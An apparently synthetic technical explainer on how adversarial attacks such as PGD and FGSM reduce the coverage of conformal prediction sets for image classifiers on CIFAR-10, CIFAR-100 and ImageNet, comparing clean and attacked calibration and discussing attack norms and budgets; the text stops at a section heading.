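# Comparing conformal prediction methods under adversarial attack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

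## Prediction sets, coverage, and what an attack does to them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label such as "dog" or "truck" to a picture. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which produce a number for every possible label, scaled so that the numbers add up to 1. People read these numbers as probabilities, but the numbers are often unreliable, and a network can give 0.99 to a wrong label.

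Conformal prediction is a statistical method that converts a neural network's output scores into a set of labels, called the *prediction set*. This set contains the true label with a probability that the user chooses beforehand, usually 90%, called the *coverage*. The guarantee holds for any network, though an inaccurate one produces large sets. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out the mathematical framework in a 2005 book, and the method has since spread to medical imaging, object detection and language models.

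The guarantee's one condition is, roughly, that the test images come from the same source as the labelled images used to set the size of the prediction sets. Tampering with the test images violates this condition. In 2022 researchers measured how much such tampering reduces coverage, and many papers since then have proposed fixes, commonly tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

### How split conformal prediction builds a set

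Nearly all of this work uses split conformal prediction, named for its split of the labelled images into two parts. The method has four steps.

1. Train the classifier on one part of the images.
2. Take n labelled images that played no part in training. They form the *calibration set*. For each of them compute a *score*, a number that says how poorly the true label fits the image according to the classifier. A higher score means a worse fit.
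3. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the *threshold*. Here 1−α is the target coverage, so α is 0.1 for a 90% target, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new image, compute the score of every possible label and keep each label whose score is at or below the threshold.

The calibration step takes only a few lines of code and doesn't require retraining the network or looking inside it. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) illustrates the step with an ImageNet example that uses about 500 calibration images.

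The n+1 in step 3 matters when n is small. With eight calibration images and a 90% target, 9 × 0.9 is 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there is no ninth score. The threshold is then infinite, and every prediction set contains every label. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) gives the condition for avoiding this as α ≥ 1/(n+1), which means at least nine calibration images for a 90% target.

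### Why the true label is in the set 90% of the time

The condition that images come from the same source is formally called *exchangeability*. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define a sequence of random quantities as exchangeable if every reordering has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool. The second case is the one that matters for benchmark experiments, because a researcher who randomly shuffles 10,000 images and splits them in half makes the two halves exchangeable.

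The coverage proof uses the rank of the test image's true-label score among the n calibration scores. If all n+1 scores are exchangeable, and leaving ties aside, the test score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n+1. The probability that it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score is therefore k/(n+1), which is at least 1−α because step 3 sets k to ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. That calibration score is the threshold, and the prediction set contains the true label exactly when the label's score does not exceed it, so coverage is at least 1−α.

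The argument holds however accurate the network is, but the network must be fixed before calibration. If it had been trained on the calibration images, their scores would tend to be too low, and the test score would no longer be equally likely to fall at any rank among them.

By the same reasoning, coverage is at most 1−α+1/(n+1) when no scores are tied. With 5,000 calibration images and a 90% target, coverage lies between 90% and 90.02%.

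That narrow range describes average coverage over many draws of the calibration set and the test image, called *marginal* coverage. Coverage with any single calibration set can be higher or lower. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026) note in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* that a user who asks for 90% may get closer to 85% if the calibration set is small. Angelopoulos and Bates's formula for this variation implies a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points for nine calibration images and about 0.4 points for 5,000. The guarantee also averages over easy and hard images, so it does not ensure 90% coverage for each kind separately. Variants of the method can guarantee that for classes or groups fixed in advance, but no method can give a useful 90% guarantee for every individual image without strong assumptions about the data.

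### The scores: HPS, APS and RAPS

Coverage holds for any score. The size of the sets, and which images they serve badly, depends heavily on the one chosen.

The simplest score is one minus the probability that the network gives the label:

HPS(x, y) = 1 − p(y)

where x is the image, y the label and p(y) its probability. A threshold of 0.60 on this score admits every label with a probability of at least 0.40. HPS tends to give the smallest sets on average. Its weakness is the single cut-off. As Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, point out, the same cut-off applies to an easy image, where one label has a probability near 1, and to a hard one, where the probability is spread thinly over many labels. The easy images end up with more than 90% coverage and the hard ones with less.

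Romano and colleagues proposed a different score, now known as APS, for adaptive prediction sets. It adds up the probabilities of all labels that the network ranks above y, plus a random fraction of y's own:

APS(x, y) = (sum of p(y′) over all labels y′ with p(y′) > p(y)) + u · p(y)

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose three labels have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their APS scores are 0.6u, 0.6 + 0.3u and 0.9 + 0.1u. If the network's probabilities were exactly right, the score of the true label would be spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every image, easy or hard, and that is what makes one threshold fair to both.

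The random term u makes it possible to hit the coverage target exactly. Suppose the target in the same example is 50% and the probabilities are correct, so the threshold is 0.5. Without u, the set would have to either contain the 0.6 label, giving 60% coverage, or be empty, giving none. With u, the top label is included whenever 0.6u is at most 0.5. This happens five times out of six, so coverage is 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5.

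APS produces large prediction sets on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. Hundreds of those labels have tiny probabilities whose order is mostly chance, and when the true label is among them, the threshold has to rise far enough to include it. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2020) introduced RAPS, which adds a penalty to the APS score for labels far down the ranking. If the penalty starts after rank 5, it is a fixed amount λ for the sixth label, 2λ for the seventh, and so on. With the network ResNeXt-101 and a 90% target, APS sets on ImageNet held 19 labels on average and RAPS sets held 2, at practically the same coverage.

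### A small change to the image

An adversarial attack alters an image slightly so that the network misclassifies it, often with a change too small for a person to see. Researchers treat the image as a list of pixel values, measure the size of the change with a *norm*, and limit it to a *budget*, ε. The ℓ2 norm gives the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and the ℓ∞ norm gives the largest change to any single value. An attack is within budget if the original image x and the altered image x̃ satisfy ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε.

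The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. PGD changes the pixel values in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's error on the true label. If a step takes the total change over the budget, PGD moves the image back within it before the next step.

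We can follow an attack through the whole procedure with a small invented example. Nine calibration images have HPS scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.13, 0.19, 0.27, 0.36, 0.48 and 0.60. For a 90% coverage target, the threshold is the ninth smallest score, 0.60. A new image has three possible labels, and the first is correct.

| | Label 1 (true) | Label 2 | Label 3 | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
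| Probability, clean image | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.03 | |
| HPS score, clean image | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.97 | labels 1 and 2 |
| Probability, attacked image | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | |
| HPS score, attacked image | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.95 | label 2 only |

On the clean image, the prediction set contains two labels, including the true one, label 1. The attack shifts probability from label 1 to label 2. This raises the true label's score from 0.45 to 0.70, which is above the threshold, so the set no longer contains the true label.

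The attack has also shrunk the set, from two labels that included the true one to a single wrong label. Users of conformal prediction normally take a small set as a sign of a clear case and a large set as a warning, so the worse answer looks more certain.

The attack breaks the proof's rank argument, which assumes that the tenth score is equally likely to land anywhere in the order. Nine of the ten scores come from clean images (some researchers attack the calibration images too), but the tenth comes from an image that the attacker altered to raise that score. Using a different score does not fix this. Under APS, the true label's score is 0.55u on the clean image, which is between 0 and 0.55. After the attack it is 0.65 + 0.30u, which is at least 0.65.

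### How far coverage falls in practice

*Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) reported the first measurements on standard benchmarks, using three public collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes and CIFAR-100 has 100. Both consist of 32 by 32 pixel colour images, each with 50,000 for training and 10,000 held out. The 2012 version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 held-out images, which the experimenters cropped to 224 by 224 pixels.

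For each collection they took a ResNet, a common type of image network, trained on clean images. They shuffled the held-out images, used half for calibration and half for testing, and repeated this 50 times with new shuffles. That gives 5,000 calibration images for each CIFAR dataset and 25,000 for ImageNet. They left the calibration images clean, attacked every test image with PGD in the ℓ2 norm, and then ran ordinary conformal prediction, with no correction for attacks, at a 90% target. With the HPS score, the results were these:

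| Dataset | Network | Budget (ℓ2) | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Coverage, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 0.125 | 89.94% | 26.7% | 27.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 0.125 | 71.03% | 12.19% | 29.24% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.25 | 75.69% | 19.59% | 38.02% |

The same procedure reached its target of 90% coverage on clean test images. At these sample sizes, random variation in the calibration set can change coverage by a fraction of a point, so it cannot explain a fall of more than 50 points.

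The accuracy columns show how often the network's top label is right, which helps explain the differences. On CIFAR-10, the top label is correct for almost exactly 90% of clean images, so prediction sets can reach the 90% target with little more than one label per image. Their coverage under attack is therefore close to the network's accuracy (27.27% against 26.7%). On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, clean accuracy is well below 90%, so the sets need extra labels to reach the target, and these sometimes include the correct label for an attacked image when the top label is wrong. Coverage under attack on these two datasets is about twice the accuracy, or a little more, but still far below the target. The ranking of the three datasets doesn't mean much because the networks, image sizes and budgets differ.

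Under attack, a prediction set can contain the right label less often than the network's top label is right. Gendler and colleagues also tested VGG-19, an older network, on CIFAR-10. Its top label was still right for 54.96% of the attacked images, but coverage with HPS fell to about 30%. This is probably because VGG-19 was right on 93.1% of clean images, which is above the coverage target, so calibration set a cut-off strict enough to exclude some correct top labels. An attack can lower the right label's probability below that cut-off while leaving it ranked first, and the set may then be empty.

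Gendler and colleagues found that average set size was about the same on clean and attacked images. The set in the invented example shrank, but over a whole test set the changes in size roughly cancelled out. A user who monitored only set size would not have noticed that most of the sets no longer contained the true label.

### What a robust method has to achieve

The goal of the repairs is *robust coverage*. In the definition that Massena and colleagues give, a method is robust for a budget ε if

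P(Y ∈ C(X̃)) ≥ 1 − α for every altered image X̃ with ‖X̃ − X‖ ≤ ε

where X is the clean test image, Y its true label and C(X̃) the prediction set for the altered image. The important word is "every". The definition sets no limit on what the attacker knows or how the attacker searches, only on the size of the change. In other respects it is as modest as the ordinary guarantee. It remains an average over images, so an attacker may still succeed against particular ones, and it says nothing at all about size. A method that always returned all 1,000 ImageNet labels would satisfy it perfectly, which is why papers report set size next to coverage.

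One kind of evidence for robust coverage is a proof that limits how far any change within the budget can raise a score. The threshold is then raised by that limit in advance, and the resulting coverage is called *certified coverage*. Suppose a proof showed that, for the network in the example, no permitted change raises any HPS score by more than 0.25. The threshold would then rise from 0.60 to 0.85. Any true label that scores at most 0.60 on the clean image scores at most 0.85 on the attacked one, so it stays in the set and the original 90% coverage still holds. The attacked image from the table would get back its set of two labels. However, any label with a probability of at least 0.15 would now enter the set, where before it needed 0.40, even if the image had not been attacked. For a real network, it is hard to find a limit that is both provable and small.

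The other kind of evidence is *empirical coverage under attack*, which is measured by attacking the test images in one particular way and counting how often the sets contain the true label. It gives an upper bound on worst-case coverage, up to sampling error. If coverage falls to 27.27% under PGD, worst-case coverage is no higher than that, which refutes the claim of 90%. Coverage of 91% under PGD doesn't show that worst-case coverage is that high, because a stronger attack within the same budget might still lower it. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can be certain a given attack has found the most damaging change.

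A proof of coverage under attack is stronger evidence than a measurement, but only if it applies to the procedure people run. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) reports that the guarantee behind RSCP, the noise-based remedy that Gendler and colleagues proposed, does not hold for the method as implemented, even though its measured coverage under attack had stayed above 90%.

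## Calibrating on clean images or on attacked images

The ordinary coverage guarantee fails under attack because the calibration images are clean and the test image is not. An experimenter can remove that mismatch by running the same attack on the calibration images before computing their scores. Published experiments use both set-ups. Attacks reduce coverage when the calibration images are clean, whereas calibrating on attacked images keeps coverage near 90% but makes the prediction sets larger.

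### Why attacked calibration restores coverage

In the attacked set-up, the experimenter fixes one attack, for example PGD with a given budget and number of steps, and applies it to every calibration image using that image's true label. The experimenter then computes the threshold from the attacked images' scores by the usual rule, and applies the same attack to each test image before classifying it.

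The attack is a function g that takes an image and its label and returns the altered image. The clean pairs (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xₙ₊₁, Yₙ₊₁) are exchangeable. Applying one function to every member of an exchangeable sequence leaves it exchangeable, so the attacked images g(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) with their labels are exchangeable too. The test image's true-label score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n+1, and coverage is at least 1−α, as in the clean case. This still holds when the attack uses random starting points, if the experimenter draws them independently for each image.

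This argument holds for any classifier and any attack strength. Even an attack that cut the network's accuracy to zero would leave coverage at 90%, so 90% coverage in this set-up is no evidence that the network or the method resists attacks. The most an attacker can do to such a system is enlarge its prediction sets. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, a 2025 paper, describes an attack designed to do this.

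The argument requires g to treat all n+1 images alike. If an attacker looks up the threshold and then alters the test image until the true label's score crosses it, the guarantee no longer holds, because the calibration images did not receive the same treatment.

The three-label example from the previous section shows the drawback of calibrating on attacked images. Suppose the attack raises the nine calibration scores to 0.11, 0.24, 0.38, 0.49, 0.66, 0.74, 0.85, 0.92 and 0.97. The threshold then rises from 0.60 to 0.97. The attacked test image had scores of 0.70, 0.35 and 0.95. Clean calibration gave it only label 2, which was wrong. Its set now contains all three labels, so it includes the true label but rules nothing out. The clean version of the image has scores of 0.45, 0.58 and 0.97, so its set also grows, from two labels to three, even though there is no attack.

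### Good coverage with nearly every label in the set

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, tested the attacked set-up on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They randomly split each dataset's 10,000 held-out images into 2,000 for calibration and 8,000 for testing, and set a coverage target of 90%. The networks had not been trained on attacked images (adversarial training). For the APS and RAPS scores, they used a 100-step PGD attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range (an ℓ∞ budget). For RSCP, the noise-based method of Gendler and colleagues, they used 20-step PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

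Coverage held for all three methods on both datasets, but the prediction sets contained nearly all of the 10 labels in CIFAR-10 and the 100 in CIFAR-100. On clean images, the sets averaged 1.03 and 2.39 labels. For comparison, nine CIFAR-10 labels drawn at random would include the true one 90% of the time.

After a hundred steps of PGD, an undefended network typically assigns almost all its probability to one wrong label. The APS score of the true label includes the probability of every label ranked above it, so it is close to 1, as are the scores of nearly all the other wrong labels. No threshold can then include 90% of the true labels and exclude those other wrong labels.

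Set beside the coverage collapse that Gendler and colleagues measured, the CIFAR-10 results look like this:

| | Clean calibration | Attacked calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Gendler and colleagues, 2022 | Liu and colleagues, 2024 |
| Score | HPS | APS and RAPS |
| Attack | PGD, ℓ2 budget 0.125 | PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
| Coverage under attack | 27.27% | near the 90% target |
| Average set size under attack | about the same as on clean images | close to all 10 labels |

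The two columns show much the same failure. A threshold calibrated on clean images leaves true labels out of the prediction sets, while one calibrated on attacked images rises until the sets include 90% of the true labels and nearly every other label too. The columns aren't a controlled comparison, though, because the networks, scores and attack budgets differ as well as the calibration. Liu and colleagues chose much stronger attacks because they considered the 0.125 budget too small to be practical. Neither experiment shows how large the sets would have been with calibration on attacked images at a budget of 0.125.

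Liu and colleagues also conclude that RSCP fails under strong attacks, but their result may not show this. In their supplement, Gendler and colleagues ran RSCP on a CIFAR-10 network trained without noisy images. The sets averaged 9 of the 10 labels, even though RSCP was calibrated on clean images and the attack budget was only 0.125. RSCP needs a network that classifies noisy images well, and with a network given standard training it may produce nearly full sets at any budget. RSCP already raises its threshold to allow for the attack, so calibrating it on attacked images would allow for the same attack twice.

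Exchangeability restricts average coverage to a narrow range, so reported coverage can be used to check the protocol. With 2,000 calibration images and no tied scores, average coverage should lie between 90% and 90.05%. In a later experiment on adversarially trained networks under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, Liu and colleagues report 93.25% on CIFAR-10 and 91.99% on CIFAR-100. Their 15 runs varied by only about half a percentage point around each average, so chance is unlikely to explain the excess. A calibration attack that did more damage than the test attack would produce such an excess, as would tied scores or a rule against returning empty sets.

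### Which set-up Gendler and colleagues used

Liu and colleagues write that they took the practice of calibrating on attacked images from Gendler and colleagues. In their conclusion, they say that both papers are limited by assuming the attack is known.

The attribution appears to be a mistake. In their main experiments, Gendler and colleagues attacked only the test images. The supplement adds experiments with other network types, clean test images, an adversarially trained network, coverage broken down by class, and a rival method for shifted data. None of these experiments uses attacked calibration images. Attacking the calibration and test images in the same way would have kept ordinary conformal prediction's coverage near 90% whatever the network, so the 27.27% figure can't have come from that setup.

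RSCP's guarantee assumes that the clean version of the test image is exchangeable with the calibration images and that the defender knows a limit on the attack's ℓ2 norm. The defender doesn't need to know which algorithm the attacker will run, whereas the coverage that Liu and colleagues report depends on that knowledge, as they acknowledge.

### When the test attack is weaker or stronger than the calibration attack

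A defender who calibrates on attacked images must choose an attack strength, and the real attacker may use a different one. Qian and Xing varied the two strengths separately in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025, later at ICML 2026).

Their theory covers the HPS score and small attacks, for which a straight-line approximation is reasonable. Let s be the steepness of the network's output at an image, meaning how fast the true label's probability falls as the image moves in the most damaging direction. An attack of strength ε_test raises the true label's score by about ε_test · s. Attacking the calibration images at strength ε_cal raises the threshold by about ε_cal · c, where c is the average steepness among images near the threshold. This gives

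coverage ≈ (1 − α) − d · (ε_test · s − ε_cal · c)

where d measures how densely the scores crowd around the threshold. Coverage should therefore rise with the calibration strength, fall with the test strength, and return to the target when the two are equal, since s averages c near the threshold. (The bound printed in the paper has 2ε_test − ε_cal where this approximation has ε_test. The two agree when the strengths match.)

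A second theorem turns this into a rule for choosing the calibration strength. Given an acceptable coverage band, such as 88% to 92%, it gives the range of test strengths over which coverage stays within that band. Increasing the calibration strength shifts this range upwards without changing its width.

Qian and Xing trained a vision transformer and a ResNet-50d on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet (a 200-class reduction of ImageNet) and MNIST (handwritten digits). They used 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing. All attacks used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in the ℓ∞ norm, which moves every pixel value by the full budget in a single step, in whichever direction raises the network's error. After calibrating at an attack strength of 8/255, they tested at strengths from 2/255 to 14/255, and after calibrating at 16/255, they tested from 10/255 to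 22/255. They trained five versions of each network, one on clean images and one each on images attacked at 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255.

These are some of the coverage figures for the vision transformer with calibration at 8/255 and a 90% target:

| Test attack | CIFAR-10, clean training | CIFAR-10, trained at 12/255 | CIFAR-100, clean training | CIFAR-100, trained at 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
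| 2/255 | 92.98% | 70.71% | 95.98% | 82.59% |
| 4/255 | 91.94% | 82.62% | 94.50% | 87.28% |
| 8/255 | 89.30% | 89.95% | 91.15% | 91.41% |
| 12/255 | 86.58% | 91.79% | 87.70% | 92.67% |
| 14/255 | 85.19% | 91.96% | 86.45% | 92.72% |

Networks trained on clean images behave as the theory predicts. On CIFAR-10, coverage stays between 88% and 92% for test attack strengths from 4/255 to 10/255. Calibrating at 16/255 moves that range of strengths to 13/255 through 18/255, and raises coverage at a test strength of 14/255 from 85.19% to 90.90%. On CIFAR-100, the range also moves up, but it widens, which the second theorem does not predict.

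These losses of a few points are small compared with the fall to 27.27%, but the prediction sets were already very large. With calibration at 8/255, the cleanly trained CIFAR-10 network returned about 8 of the 10 labels on average, and the CIFAR-100 network about 70 of the 100. Eight labels picked at random from ten would include the true one 80% of the time, so coverage had little room to fall. Set size also barely changed as the test attack grew stronger (from 7.97 to 7.91 labels on CIFAR-10).

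For the networks trained at 12/255, both trends reverse. Coverage rises as the test attack gets stronger, and raising the calibration strength from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers CIFAR-10 coverage from 91.96% to 89.84% at a test strength of 14/255. The same reversal occurs on both CIFAR datasets for the networks trained at 16/255. These results, from Qian and Xing's own tables, contradict their statement that the results agree with their theorems across all models and datasets.

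A likely reason is that a network trained on single-step attacks of one strength learns to recognise the pattern those attacks leave, and then classifies such images more easily than less altered ones. The theory assumes that a larger attack always raises the true label's score, which is evidently not true for these networks.

The reversal matters because a budget is an upper limit. An attacker who may change pixel values by 8/255 can also change them by only 2/255, and against the CIFAR-10 network trained at 12/255, the smaller change lowers coverage to 70.71%. Calibrating at the full budget therefore doesn't protect against every attack within it. The experiments also don't test other attack methods at the same budget. Qian and Xing chose FGSM for so large a grid partly because it takes little compute, but PGD usually finds more damaging changes of the same size, so a threshold set with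 FGSM at 8/255 may be too low for PGD at 8/255.

The rows for the MNIST transformer trained at 4/255 look like a malfunction. Coverage and set size are both zero at every test strength, including those where the calibration and test attacks match and exchangeability would put coverage near 90%.

### Taking the largest threshold over several known attacks

A defender who expects one of several attacks can calibrate against each and keep the largest threshold. Luo, Bao and colleagues (2024) do this on collections of small medical images in *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging*. They calibrate on unattacked images and on images attacked with FGSM, PGD and two other published attacks. Coverage is at least 90% in each of these cases, because the largest threshold is at least as high as the one calibrated for that case. The prediction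 sets are larger than necessary under the milder attacks.

Carlevaro, Oneto and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient and Robust Conformal Prediction under a Realistic Threat Model*, also recalibrate the threshold for a stated set of known attacks, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet. They argue that this restriction is realistic because finding the most damaging change to an image is computationally intractable in general. A proof that covers every change within the budget therefore includes changes that no attacker could find in practice, which makes the prediction sets larger. They add that some of these security claims cannot be falsified. When somebody discovers a new attack, the defender adds it to the list and recalibrates.

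The point about overhead is fair. The point about falsifiability is weaker, because a single attack within the budget that pushed coverage clearly below the certified level would refute the certificate. The list gives no guarantee against a new attack until the defender learns of it, and an attacker who knows the list has a strong incentive to use an attack that isn't on it.

A small change in settings can produce an attack that is not on the list. Each entry specifies a norm, a budget, a number of steps, a step size, and the network whose gradients the attack follows, so PGD with 20 steps is a different entry from PGD with 100. In the version of their method for a single known attack, Luo and colleagues generate the attacked images against an undefended network and then score them with a defended one. An attacker who works on the defended network directly is therefore running an attack that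 the calibration did not include.

The theorem covers an attacker who applies one listed attack to every image, but not a stronger attacker who runs all of them and keeps the most damaging result for each image. Suppose the list holds two attacks, and each pushes the true label out of the set for 10% of images. If those are different images, choosing the more damaging attack for each image lowers coverage to 80%. With five such attacks, coverage could fall to 50%. The defender can extend the guarantee to this attacker by treating "the worst of the listed attacks for this image" as an attack in its own right and calibrating on each image's highest score, but the resulting threshold is at least as high and usually higher.

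### When attacked calibration matches a real deployment

Calibrating on attacked images is a reasonable model when the defender can run the same process that will alter the test images, and whoever controls that process won't change it in response. A public program that perturbs photographs before people upload them, with default settings that most users keep, would come close. The defender could run it on a labelled set and calibrate on the output. A fraudster who can query the classifier and try one method after another doesn't fit these conditions, because they act after the threshold is set and have no reason to keep using the attack it was calibrated on.

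The defender also needs to know how common the attack is. If only one image in a hundred is attacked, calibrating entirely on attacked images makes the prediction sets for the other ninety-nine unnecessarily large. Calibrating on a mix with the same proportion of attacked images lowers the threshold and brings overall coverage back to 90%, but coverage on the attacked images could be close to zero and lower the average by only about one percentage point.

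Calibrating on clean images matches a more common situation, in which someone calibrates a classifier on ordinary labelled images and an attacker later alters the test images. The test images are then not exchangeable with the calibration images, so exchangeability cannot explain why a method keeps its coverage.

Researchers can also calibrate on attacked images to compare networks under the same attack. Two networks are hard to rank if one has 60% coverage with small sets and the other has 75% with larger ones. Calibrating each on its own attacked images brings both to about 90% coverage, and their set sizes then show how much information each network retains under that attack. Liu and colleagues do this for most of their paper to compare methods of adversarial training. The comparison requires no assumptions about what an unknown attacker would do, but the ranking holds only for the attack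 used.

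## The attack's norm and budget

The results also depend on how much the attacker may change each image. Most of the CIFAR-10 attacks described so far had a budget of 0.125 in the ℓ2 norm or 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The second number is about a quarter of the first (8/255 is about 0.031), but it allows a much stronger attack.

### What each norm lets an attacker do

An image is a list of d values, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), which here run from 0 for dark to 1 for full brightness. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and a cropped ImageNet image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. If an attacker changes the i-th value by δᵢ, the three usual norms of the change are:

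- ℓ1: |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_d|
- ℓ2: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)
- ℓ∞: the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δ_d|

The images within ε of the original form a *ball* around it, although only the ℓ2 ball is round.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker may change every value in the image by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. This usually adds a faint grain to the whole image. An ℓ1 budget limits the total change, so it permits large changes to a few pixels. A budget of 12, for example, can turn four black pixels white. The ℓ2 norm falls between the two. A budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change one value by half its range, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by about 2.3/255 each.

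### The customary budgets and the dispute over them

The ℓ2 budgets commonly used in conformal prediction come from Gendler and colleagues, who used 0.125 on both CIFAR datasets and 0.25 on ImageNet. They chose these values because each already causes a large drop in an undefended network's accuracy. Later papers that obtain guarantees by adding random noise have often kept the same values. The budgets used in proofs remain small. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports ImageNet results at an ℓ2 budget of 0.14.

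General research on adversarial robustness uses larger budgets. On CIFAR, the usual budgets are 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞. For the ℓ1 norm, *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses 2 and 4 against ordinary CIFAR networks and 10 and 20 against ordinary ImageNet networks. Against networks trained to resist attacks, it uses budgets of up to 12 on CIFAR and 255 on ImageNet.

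Liu and colleagues object that the small ℓ2 budgets are impractical, and dismiss the attacks in earlier conformal work as "toy adversarial noise".

One defence of the small budgets is that the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction on CIFAR-10 already collapses at 0.125, so a larger change would show little more. Another is that provable guarantees are of little use at much larger budgets. When Yan and colleagues corrected RSCP's guarantee, the method produced only trivial sets at these same budgets, including sets with every label. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) reports that the previous leading certified method also returned every label at larger radii.

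Robustness proofs for a single predicted label cover larger budgets. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) classifies ImageNet images by a vote over many noisy copies of each image. The winning label was correct and provably unchanged under any ℓ2 perturbation up to 0.5 for 49% of the images, and up to 2.0 for 19%. At the 0.5 radius, a conformal method with a 90% coverage target would also have to keep the true label in its prediction set for most of the other 51%, which it can do only by adding labels to the set.

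Prediction sets can still be useful at larger budgets. Liu and colleagues used networks trained on attacked images and obtained sets that averaged 2.54 labels on CIFAR-10 and 14.29 on CIFAR-100 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. However, the sets' coverage is guaranteed only for the attack used in calibration.

Liu and colleagues' objection is sound as a warning about security, because a real attacker can exceed a budget of 0.125, and a change four times as large is still hard to see. The objection is weaker as a criticism of the comparisons, because nobody can rank certified methods at a budget of 0.5 if they all return every label.

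### Converting one norm into another

For any change to an image with d values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

The first two are equal when the attacker changes a single value, and the last two are equal when the attacker changes every value by the same amount. The factor √d is about 55 for CIFAR and 388 for ImageNet. The customary budgets then compare as follows:

| Images | Norm and budget | Largest change to one value | Change per value if spread evenly | Greatest ℓ2 length |
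|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR | ℓ2, 0.125 | 32/255 | 0.58/255 | 0.125 |
| CIFAR | ℓ2, 0.5 | 128/255 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| CIFAR | ℓ1, 4 | full range | 0.33/255 | 2 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.25 | 64/255 | 0.16/255 | 0.25 |
| ImageNet | ℓ1, 20 | full range | 0.03/255 | 4.5 |

(An ℓ1 budget of 4 has a greatest ℓ2 length of 2 because no value can change by more than 1. The longest change moves four values across their full range, and √4 is 2.)

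An attacker who moves every value of a CIFAR image by 8/255 covers an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, about fourteen times the ℓ2 budget of 0.125. The same ε allows very different changes in different norms. With ε = 0.125, an attacker could change every value by 32 brightness steps under ℓ∞, which would be easy to see, but only by about half a step under ℓ2.

Ordinary image files store only whole steps, so an attacker who has to submit such a file can't change a value by half a step. If the attacker changes values by one step each, a budget of 0.125 allows changes to about 1,016 of a CIFAR image's 3,072 values. On ImageNet, a budget of 0.25 allows changes to about 4,064 of 150,528 values, which is under 3%. Benchmark attacks usually skip the rounding and use fractions of a step.

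### Covering an ℓ∞ attack with an ℓ2 proof

A proof for one norm gives only weak protection against attacks in another. To cover every ℓ∞ change of size ε, an ℓ2 ball needs a radius of √d · ε, where d is the number of input values. This is the distance from the center of the ℓ∞ cube to its corners. Covering 8/255 therefore takes an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 on CIFAR and 12.2 on ImageNet. A proof at an ℓ2 radius of 0.125 on CIFAR covers ℓ∞ changes of only up to 0.58/255, which is less than one brightness step.

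*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) examines how image size affects the ℓ∞ radius that proofs relying on random noise can certify. Its experiment resized CIFAR-10 images to 32, 48 and 64 pixels a side and certified a ResNet-110 on each size. The results were consistent with a radius that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) proves related limits for other norms and finds the guarantees weakest for ℓ∞. These limits concern noise-based proofs, whereas methods that bound the network's calculations can work with ℓ∞ directly.

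An ℓ∞ proof doesn't cover ℓ2 attacks well either. A proof for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 guarantees protection against ℓ2 attacks only up to the same radius, about 0.031, because an ℓ2 attacker can put the whole change into one channel of one pixel.

### The same budget on a larger image

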